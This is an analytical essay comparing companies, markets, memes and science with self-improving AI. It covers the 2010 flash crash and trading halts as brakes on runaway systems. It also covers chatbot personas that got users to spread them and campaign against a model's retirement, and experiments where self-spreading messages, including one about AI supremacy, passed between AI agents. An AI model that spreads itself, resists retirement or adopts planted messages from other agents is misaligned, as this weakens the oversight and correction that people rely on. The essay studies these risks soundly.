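The best-known version of the comparison between capitalism and AI comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) started from Elon Musk's story of an AI tasked with picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more, and in doing so destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they already knew technology start-ups, which also hope to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and avoid outside control.

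Much of his argument is about insight, which he defined as the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He had found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and still lack an ability that nearly every adult has, until he realised that corporations lack it too. The people in charge may have insight, but capitalism discourages them from using it, because it replaces their judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. He concluded that the fear of superintelligence was probably sincere but reflected no real threat, and that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image".

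The corporate example weakens his case against the AI threat. If companies full of people with insight still do harm because of their incentives, then insight is not enough to prevent harm. An AI could likewise understand that nobody wanted the strawberry fields and plant them anyway.

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted that companies and a future superintelligence might both know what people value but have no incentive to act on it. He wrote that Facebook "knows" people enjoy spending time with friends offline, since it is made of people who know that, but it has no incentive to help them do so.

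Alexander denied that the resemblance between companies and a runaway AI shows that AI is harmless. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody cited the budget as evidence against black holes when astronomers were unsure whether they existed. He thought Chiang's inference was even worse, because companies and AI share a real mechanism. A fusion power plant would work in some ways like a star, but it would be absurd to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one. This seems right, and a shared mechanism is a reason to expect similar trouble from AI.

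Alexander also disputed Chiang's account of where the fear came from. Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed the argument before Silicon Valley became interested. Even if technology billionaires were describing themselves, that would be a reason to give less weight to their opinions, but not to other people's arguments. Alexander compared dismissing AI risk on these grounds to dismissing global warming because many Hollywood celebrities worry about it and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment.

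Several readers replied in the comments that Alexander had misread the essay. One, writing as komponisto, said that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, which Chiang considered dangerous in much the same ways that technology billionaires expect AI to be. On this reading, Chiang used a fear his readers already knew to make a familiar system look strange, and he was not arguing about whether AI is safe. Chiang's later remarks fit this reading. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most anxieties about technology are best understood as anxiety about "how capitalism will use technology", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

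The defence covers most of the essay, but not Chiang's claim that the program AlphaGo Zero gave him no reason to worry about superintelligence, partly because its techniques were no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. That claim is about AI, and no fact about Facebook or Uber supports it. Alexander told a commenter that he would answer a direct argument about AI if Chiang made one. Chiang made one in 2021, in a New Yorker essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible. That argument depends on how self-improvement works, not on the comparison with capitalism.

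Another commenter, yodelyak, connected the two worries by arguing that companies that aim mainly to make money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so making companies behave better is part of making AI safe. This version keeps the most useful part of Chiang's essay without requiring anyone to decide whether corporations or AI are the real danger.

### Large models as a social technology

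Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that the large models behind chatbots belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data. The writers think both Chiang's technologists and their critics start from a mistaken idea of what AI is.

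Two of the four, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. Their main concept is coarse-graining, which means replacing a complicated reality with a simpler description that keeps only some of its features.

The price of tin is a coarse-graining, a summary that loses detail. A closed mine and a new use for tin can produce the same price, so nobody can work out the cause from the price alone. A census category is also a coarse-graining. A surgeon with a private practice and a man who sells umbrellas in the street may both tick "self-employed", and an official who sees only the totals cannot tell them apart. A language model similarly keeps the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text and loses much of the detail.

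Some people can profit at others' expense from the details a coarse-graining leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade had required grain to be 95 per cent clean. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one load at 99 per cent and another at 91 per cent, pay the lower price for the second, mix them equally and sell everything as top grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed but found it hard to explain how.

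Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but a system can compress information and also be an agent. Macaques, one of their own examples, use signals of submission to keep track of who would win a fight. Those signals are a coarse-graining, and a macaque is certainly an agent. Companies may be another example, though Farrell and Shalizi would disagree, since they think the older systems of modern life have nothing that deserves to be called intention. List's argument from explanation supports attributing intention to companies, if not to markets.

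The claim also fits the AI of late 2026 less well than it fitted earlier chatbots. Developers now place a model inside a program that gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and repeats. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, worked for twelve hours on proofs and chip code, and could use the scores of earlier attempts to improve later ones. According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents can act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and design new goals. AI agents now do at least some of this. It is less clear how far they design new goals, since people set these tasks. But by List's conditions, a system can be an agent while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

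Farrell and colleagues accepted in 2025 that future systems might be more like agents, but denied that making large models bigger would produce them. Size alone may not have been enough, since developers also added tools, memory and training by trial and error. The 2025 paper may therefore have been right about a model that only produces text but be a poor guide to a system built around one.

Farrell and Shalizi kept to their position in 2026. They argue that language models are not optimisers, although an optimiser adjusts their settings during training. They also cite research by Hägele and colleagues in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. But they follow the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people seldom optimise and usually settle for what is good enough. People are still agents despite this, and despite often being incoherent.

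Their stronger point is that even a very capable AI would have to simplify the world and would therefore lose information. A model trained to do well on average tends to do worse in rare situations, sometimes without any sign that its output is less reliable. Better computation also cannot settle what to do when aims conflict. In its work programme of the 1930s, the American government had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no formula can determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could take the politics out of government, but they do not show that AI cannot act.

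### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most markets move at about the speed of the people trading in them. By 2010, American stock and futures markets moved faster than that because programs placed a large share of the orders.

Prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of the debt crisis in Greece. That afternoon an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company set a program to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

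This rule tied the program's selling speed to the market's trading volume. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next, and if volume doubled, it would try to sell 9,000. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, passing the same contracts back and forth.

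| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell as well, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
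| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |

The fall spread to shares within minutes. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but it left the market short of buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with bids of a cent, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier. Some were at a cent or less and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell as far as almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, but the main indices ended the day only about 3 per cent down.

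The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September, nearly five months after a crash that had lasted minutes. The regulators emphasised the large automated sale, which began when buyers were already scarce, and how other programs responded to it. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton summed up the joint report by saying there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

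CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the attention on one seller in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010). It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. But the program was set to trade 9 per cent of the volume, so its share would have been much the same on a quiet day. It also only sold, while many of the other trades were between firms that soon reversed them. American prosecutors later accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. How much he contributed is still in dispute.

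The five-second pause probably did more than anything else to end the fall in the E-mini. During the pause, nobody could sell at a lower price and buyers' orders had time to arrive, although five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything. Stopping everyone at once helped, whereas firms had made matters worse by withdrawing from the share market one by one.

Regulators soon introduced similar pauses for shares. From June 2010, exchanges stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC later banned the one-cent placeholder quotes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the first pauses with a system that, for most large shares, blocks trades more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

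The SEC also tightened an older market-wide rule, which had not halted trading on 6 May because prices had not fallen far enough. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next day. This rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Futures exchanges have kept their own, faster automatic pauses. CME's paused trading several times on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about tariffs, according to the data company Databento.

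Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds while the shares in them were not trading.

These brakes work even when nobody understands the crash. At 2:45 on 6 May nobody knew what was happening, but the exchange's computers could stop the crash because every E-mini trade had to pass through them. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers could install a similar brake, but it would not have that control over copies running elsewhere.

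### The five questions applied to markets

A market tends toward a result but has no goal of its own. When people say that capitalism wants growth, they are describing what owners, managers and governments want. This makes a market harder to bargain with than a company, because no one can make promises on its behalf.

Markets run with less direction than companies or states do, but they still depend on people to enforce contracts, and the fastest markets depend on an exchange that someone operates.

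People set up new markets, so markets do not copy themselves. Business practices do spread, because firms imitate whatever makes money and those that refuse may go bankrupt. This competition resembles the way war selected among European states, though it usually works faster and causes fewer deaths.

Markets reward anyone who finds a cheaper way to make something, and some of the profits fund the search for further improvements. The results have been large but gradual. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Trading sped up much faster. On the New York Stock Exchange, the average time to carry out a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, halving about every 15 months. However, engineers made those improvements, and faster trading did not make prices more accurate.

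Laws, taxes, customers and trading halts have all limited what markets do. Governments have also closed markets, but have found it much harder to abolish them. The New York Stock Exchange shut for more than four months when the First World War began, but brokers were soon trading shares in the street nearby. Soviet Russia banned most private trade after the revolution, but people kept trading illegally, and in 1921 Lenin made much of it legal again.

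## Memes: ideas that spread whether or not they help the people who hold them

The Soviet ban on private trade failed partly because people still knew how to trade and could teach one another. Skills, beliefs and habits pass from person to person without a company or government organising them. Some writers therefore think that ideas form a self-running system of their own, which evolves much as living things do.

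### Dawkins's proposal

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) argued that evolution requires replicators, but that these need not be genes. He thought human culture had produced a new kind of replicator, which he called the meme. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases, fashions and ways of making pots.

Evolution by selection needs copying, variation, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. Suppose villagers copy a bread recipe from one another by hand and sometimes make mistakes. If one mistake leaves out the second kneading, and people pass that version on more often because it saves work, it will become the usual recipe even if the bread is worse.

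Dawkins found a real example in "Auld Lang Syne", where extra words have spread even though they do nothing for the people who sing them. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggested that the hard consonants in "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong version even when most of the singers have it right.

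A replicator can therefore seem to have interests without having a mind. Dawkins wrote that purpose is "only a metaphor" here. An idea "wants" to spread only in the sense that the ideas we find around us are mostly ones people tend to repeat. What makes people repeat an idea may be bad for them, or at least for their genes. Dawkins gave the example of priestly celibacy, which no one can inherit but which could spread if unmarried priests have more time to recruit others.

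The Shakers, a Christian sect, spread their beliefs even though those beliefs required celibacy. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, nearly all converts or adopted children. When converts stopped coming, there were no Shaker children to replace them, and only a handful of members remain.

Dawkins was more tentative than many of his followers. In notes to the 1989 edition, he said he was not sure that culture has what Darwinian evolution needs. He had wanted to show that DNA need not be the only replicator.

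### The arithmetic of spread

Whether an idea spreads or dies out depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces. Epidemiologists use the same sum for diseases:

new carriers per carrier = contacts per day × chance of passing it on at each contact × days spent passing it on.

Suppose people who hear a rumour each talk to five new people a day, convince 2 per cent of them and lose interest after nine days. Each carrier then produces 5 × 0.02 × 9 = 0.9 new ones. If they lose interest after eleven days instead, each produces 1.1. Starting from 1,000 carriers, the nine-day rumour has about 120 carriers after 20 generations (1,000 × 0.9^20), and the eleven-day rumour has about 6,700 (1,000 × 1.1^20).

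A rumour can reach many people before it dies out, even if each carrier passes it to fewer than one new person on average. If that average is R, the total number of people who ever carry the rumour is 1/(1 − R) times the number who started with it, or 10 times at R = 0.9 and 100 times at R = 0.99. If R is above one, the rumour grows until its carriers mostly meet people who have already heard it.

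*Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) found that, on average, only 0.27 per cent of a user's followers, or about one in 370, share a tweet. The average cascade (a tweet and all the retweets that descend from it) contained about 60 tweets, of which 57 led to no further sharing. Most of the spread therefore came from a few people with large audiences, and long chains were rare.

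### The family tree of a chain letter

Chain letters are a convenient test of Dawkins's idea because the text survives on paper. The physicist Charles Bennett collected 33 versions of one letter between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to people who sent it on and threatened those who did not with misfortune or death. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma worked out how the versions were related.

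They used a file compression program, which saves space by spotting repetition. Two letters that share a lot of text take up less room when the program compresses them together:

relatedness = (A + B − AB) ÷ AB,

where A and B are the compressed sizes of the two letters and AB is the compressed size of the pair. If each letter compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,600, their relatedness is 400/1,600, or 25 per cent. Identical letters score 100 per cent and unrelated ones score zero. Another program then turned the scores for every pair into a family tree.

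Letters with the same peculiarity nearly always ended up on the same branch. Bennett and colleagues think most changes happened when a photocopy became too faint to read and somebody retyped it. Unfamiliar names changed most, since a typist cannot tell when they are wrong. One office employee has 23 different names across the collection. In older letters a General Welch lost his life, but in later ones Gene Welch lost his wife, and "his death" in the next phrase became "her death" to match. One letter combined features of two branches, presumably because its writer had a letter from each.

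This is good evidence of copying and of variation that later copies inherit. It is weaker evidence of selection, because we cannot tell from 33 letters how many copies people made of each version. But the parts that got people to pass the letter on did not change, as we would expect if versions without them left no descendants. The evidence is also limited because the collection began as a hobby, most of the letters were undated, and the researchers had to choose where to root the tree.

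### True and false news on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral tested whether truth helps a story spread. They traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people, of stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The fact-checkers agreed with one another on 95 to 98 per cent of the verdicts.

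False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, after allowing for the posting account's age, activity and number of followers. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1 per cent of retweet chains for false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts sped up both kinds equally, so Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people were responsible for the difference. False stories were less like what users had seen in the previous 60 days. That may be why people shared them more, but the study could not show that novelty was the cause.

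A 70 per cent difference in sharing can produce a much larger difference in reach. If each person who shares a true story leads, on average, 0.55 others to share it, the average cascade includes about 2.2 people (1/(1 − 0.55)). Raising 0.55 by 70 per cent, to 0.935, increases that average to about 15 people.

Later work supports this reading. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that true and false news cascades of equal size have much the same shape. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes their conclusion that the two kinds differ "primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process". False news therefore seems to spread in the same way as true news, only more readily. However, *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) still found differences in how people retweeted the two kinds after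 controlling for cascade size.

Studies elsewhere have found similar results, though not always strong ones. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that false stories on Weibo, a Chinese social network, spread through longer chains of sharing than true ones. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which used a smaller Chilean sample, found that false stories took two hours to reach a size that true ones reached in six, but the difference in chain length was weak.

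These results come from stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate, which leaves out most ordinary news, but Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results from a second sample that students had checked. People may also share a story without believing it, so retweet counts don't measure how many people were persuaded. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* compares sharing to gossip, which people pass on for social reasons.

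### The case against memetics

Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" about how accurately people copy ideas. If each retelling of a story keeps 90 per cent of its details, only about 12 per cent survive 20 retellings. Yet some folk tales have kept recognisable plots for centuries.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly rebuild ideas instead of copying them. A listener hears a few sentences, infers what the speaker meant and fills in the rest from what they already know. Suppose ten people in a row each copy the previous person's drawing. A meaningless scribble will soon change beyond recognition, but a slightly crooked five-pointed star will remain a star, because each person recognises it and draws the star they already know. In a 2000 paper, Sperber wrote that something is a true copy only if the information that makes it resemble the original comes from the original.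 The tenth star doesn't meet this condition, because most of its information came from what the people drawing it already knew.

Dawkins suggested that instructions can survive even when someone carries them out badly. A child who folds a paper boat badly may still have learned the right folds and can teach them to someone else. Sperber replied that the child has to work out what the instructions are, which again requires knowledge the child did not get by copying.

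A separate complaint is that memetics never became a working science. The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005, and in its final issue Bruce Edmonds wrote that the field had failed to produce substantive results. After an idea has spread, anyone can say it must have been good at spreading, but predicting which idea will spread next requires psychological knowledge of what people find frightening, useful or funny.

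Sperber's objection seems right for most spoken culture, but how far an idea spreads still depends on how many listeners become new carriers, whether they copy the idea or rebuild it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, also showed that a population's habits can evolve even when individuals copy poorly, as long as people tend to learn from some neighbours more than others. Dawkins's stricter picture fits best where the copying is mechanical, as with photocopies and retweets.

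### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) argued in *Temes* that computers, which copy almost perfectly, are giving rise to a third replicator, after genes and memes. In her account, genes produced brains that could imitate, which let memes evolve, and people who carried those memes then built machines that could copy information on their own. In another piece for the National Humanities Center (2010), she defined this third replicator, the teme, as "information copied, varied and selected by machine".

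For temes to be distinct from memes, machines must do the copying, varying and selecting without people. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, which uses Blackmore's later spelling, reports that she thinks this has now happened, and mentions the software with which Amazon and Google vary and select advertisements. The example only partly fits, because the software favours the advertisements that people click on, so people still do much of the selecting. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a blog post by a former enthusiast for memes, called an earlier version of Blackmore's argument handwaving.

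*AI as a powerful meme, via CGP Grey* reproduces remarks in which Grey, a video-maker, applies similar reasoning to AI. He compares AI with biological weapons rather than nuclear ones because a germ, unlike a bomb, can escape by accident and then change in ways its makers never expected. People tried to stop smallpox without first asking whether it had thoughts. Grey expects AI systems to face the same pressure as germs to persist and spread, whatever their builders intend.

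One commenter replied that evolution matters much less for AI than design does, partly because software corrects copying errors far better than genes do. Another answered that Grey was talking about which systems society rewards and keeps. That kind of selection is real, but it favours only what the people choosing respond to, which may include flattery.

### Chatbot personas that users pass on

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that seemed to get their users to spread them. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A typical user announced on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened", then posted manifestos in its name about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Many also shared "seeds" (prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots) and "spores"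 (files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere).

The wave began to fade in August 2025, probably because OpenAI retired GPT-4o that month. Users grieved and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. As one would expect from Grey's argument, their attachment kept the model running, whether or not anything in the model aimed at that result.

Lopez's evidence is extensive but anecdotal. Lopez searched hundreds of accounts by hand for such cases, but had no comparison group and did not estimate how many users never had the experience. The closest Lopez came to an experiment was trying a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, where about half produced the right kind of persona.

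A commenter objected that the parasite comparison leaves out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has a reason to post on its behalf. The commenter compared the essay to an account of Christianity as a text that infects people, one that never mentions what Christians believe. Another reader answered that personas claiming to be sentient will spread better whether or not the claim is true. The two explanations are compatible, since users share the texts because of what they believe, and selection makes texts that inspire such beliefs more common.

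*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text, not the persona it produces, so a harmful pattern could produce a kind and sincere persona. It predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear for different routes of spread, such as private conversations and public posts. It would count against the theory if the personas still looked alike in late 2026. Testing this would require a systematic sample of personas.

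### Measuring spread between AI agents

The social network Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, admits only AI agents. It soon claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). On those figures, over a million agents had never posted. Posts about a machine takeover caused alarm, but *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites press reports that people had written them as a joke. According to references in *Form Without Function* (2026), the security firm Wiz found a flaw that let outsiders control the network, and Meta bought Moltbook in March.

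In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents influenced one another. They took ten posts by an agent, picked out those with the most and fewest votes, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They were not, and shuffling the votes at random gave the same result. After agents commented on a post, their own posts did not become more similar to it either. No group of agents stayed influential for long.

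This is strong evidence against widespread imitation in Moltbook's first weeks. The method averages over many posts, so it could still miss an idea that caught on with only a few agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found little sustained conversation there, but left open the possibility that agents influence each other in ways that don't resemble human friendship.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled experiments that Moltbook could not provide. They had a language model write messages meant to spread a belief or an action, tested how well each spread, and had the model write variations on the best. In one setting, an agent carrying such a message joined five others on a coding project. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of each conversation afterwards, so a message lasted only if an agent saved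 it in its files.

Some messages spread well between AI agents. On one coding project, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began planning software to translate whale song after a colleague lectured them on whale welfare. Agents on that model resisted a message about AI supremacy, but agents on Gemini 3 Flash accepted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Among the messages that called for an action, the most successful spread to roughly half of the agents that met a carrier, meaning an agent that already held the message. At that rate, a message reaches a growing number of agents if each carrier meets more than two others, because each then passes it to more than one agent on average.

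Sperber's objection applied to AI agents too. When agents retold a message in their own words, it often kept spreading, but its meaning changed. One message about American dominance became a note about the Linux computers the agents were running on. The messages that kept their content usually got agents to copy them word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and that warned agents sometimes persuaded carriers to drop the idea. Agents with work to do passed messages on less often than idle ones. Persuasive posts alone never spread far on a local copy of Moltbook, and the team found several attempts to spread such ideas on the real network, but no great success. They call the risk real but limited. More capable models tended to resist better, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4, for example, was about as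 susceptible as the much smaller Haiku when the message called for an action.

The experiments give some support to Lopez's account. Whatever their subject, the messages drifted towards consciousness, persistence and resonance, much as the personas of 2025 had. This could mean that such themes are persuasive to language models. But the models may also have learned the themes from the posts Lopez described, which many users published hoping to influence later models.

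The process also came close to meeting Blackmore's definition, because machines did the copying, the variation and nearly all the selection, although people still chose what to select for.

### The five questions applied to memes

A meme has no goal and meets none of List's conditions for agency, although its carriers usually do.

Ideas spread without anyone in charge, though people can promote them with advertising or propaganda. Until recently, an idea could spread only if people understood it and passed it on, but AI agents can now do both.

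Memes are more plausibly replicators than companies, states or markets are. They need people or machines to copy them, but a flu virus also needs a cell to replicate. A computer worm depends on its host less than a rumour does because it carries its own copying instructions.

Selection can make an idea better at spreading without making it truer or more useful, and it can do this much faster than genes change. Dawkins pointed out that Chaucer could not have held a conversation with a modern Englishman, though only about twenty generations separate them. But a meme does not use its abilities to improve itself, and nothing in the chain letters or the experiments suggests that each gain made the next come faster.

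Competition for attention limits the spread of ideas, as does running out of people who have not heard them. Corrections can also slow false ideas. On X, users can write and rate notes that correct a post, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that these notes considerably reduced the spread of false posts. An idea that badly harms its carriers also tends to lose them, as Shakerism did. *Persona Parasitology* points out that this protects people only while ideas need people to spread. Ideas that passed only between AI agents could harm people without losing carriers, which would matter more if AI took over much of the work of making and sharing culture.

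## Science and technology as systems that improve themselves

Scientists and engineers use what they already know to find out more, and they design each generation of computer chips on computers that use the previous one. A rumour, by contrast, can become catchier as it spreads but does nothing to improve itself. Science and technology are therefore the closest existing thing to a self-improving system, and their history is some evidence about what self-improving AI would do.

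### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, thinks this history counts against an intelligence explosion. In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that self-improving systems are common and that none of them explodes. Better manufacturing robots can make even better ones. A larger empire can raise a larger army and conquer more land, and an investor with more money can make more money.

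Chollet gave two reasons why such systems grow steadily or level off. Improving one part makes another part the bottleneck, and growth provokes opposition. In science, more knowledge means longer training and narrower specialists. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His earlier essay *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) stressed that progress had stayed linear even though the number of scientists and engineers grew exponentially. He doesn't deny that people can speed research up. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that self-improvement is real but said bottlenecks usually keep it from becoming an explosion.

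Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His shortest answer was that world GDP has grown exponentially on almost any timescale, so people must have kept finding ways around the bottlenecks. He also objected that self-improving loops run at very different speeds. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, in which each neutron releases more neutrons, is dangerous even though slower loops exist elsewhere.

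Chollet had also argued that a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person does, since people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike, so the gap between clever and average people is a poor guide to what a mind built differently could do. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had worked out. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself in that time because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. It is much weaker evidence about sciences that depend on slow experiments, such as drug trials.

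On science itself, the two disagreed less than it seems. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, and he noted that every new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can be copied. His point about GDP is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the number of people doing research also grew exponentially. We would expect steady growth from a rapidly growing number of researchers if each discovery made the next one harder.

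### A team that built tools for building tools

Yudkowsky had debated the same subject in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

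Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart had not.

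Yudkowsky answered that too little of each improvement fed back into the next. A word processor might make someone 20 per cent more productive at writing but only 2 per cent better at having the ideas that lead to better computers. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain k times as large. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, the same formula as for a rumour that is dying out. With k at 0.2, a first gain of 50 per cent leads to a total gain of 62.5 per cent. The gains continue without limit only if k reaches 1.

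Engelbart's team also depended on progress made by others, including the producers of the chips and electricity it bought. If a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed that outsiders had done most of the work of improving these systems. They disagreed about whether AI would change this. Yudkowsky thought that a machine mind could take over more and more of the outsiders' intellectual work. Hanson saw no reason to treat changes to a mind's design as a special case, since many earlier inventions had also widened the range of things people could improve. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

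Today's AI companies resemble UberTool more than Engelbart's team did, because their products can help improve themselves. But the companies still rely on outside factories for chips and learn a great deal from one another.

### Organisations that try to think better

In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at Berkeley's School of Information, argued that organisations already improve themselves. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it. He was answering Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who had said that the brains in an organisation can be no larger than skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations also have warehouses of computers. They also hire analysts, buy software and fund AI research, all of which can improve their decisions. On this view,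 anyone who fears an unfriendly intelligence that makes itself smarter should already be worried about organisations.

Companies improve themselves, but the improvements have been modest. If companies could easily make themselves far more capable, competition would have pushed many to do so by now.

One obstacle is that a company cannot redesign its employees' brains. It can reorganise its departments or buy better software, but such gains tend to come only once. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. A compiler that makes programs faster can compile its own code and become faster itself, but the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

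Companies also slow themselves down. Yudkowsky mentions the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, a feature of a couple of hundred lines of code that 43 people debated for over a year. When a company finds a better way to make decisions, rivals can copy it, and employees who leave take much of what they know with them. It is also hard to tell whether a company's decision-making has improved, because a good decision can turn out badly. Managers therefore have more reason to work on this year's sales than on how the company makes decisions.

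These obstacles shrink as more of an organisation's thinking moves into software, so Benthall's claim fits an AI company better than it fits a brewery. But he doubted that software could improve itself explosively either. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, they cancel and growth is only linear.

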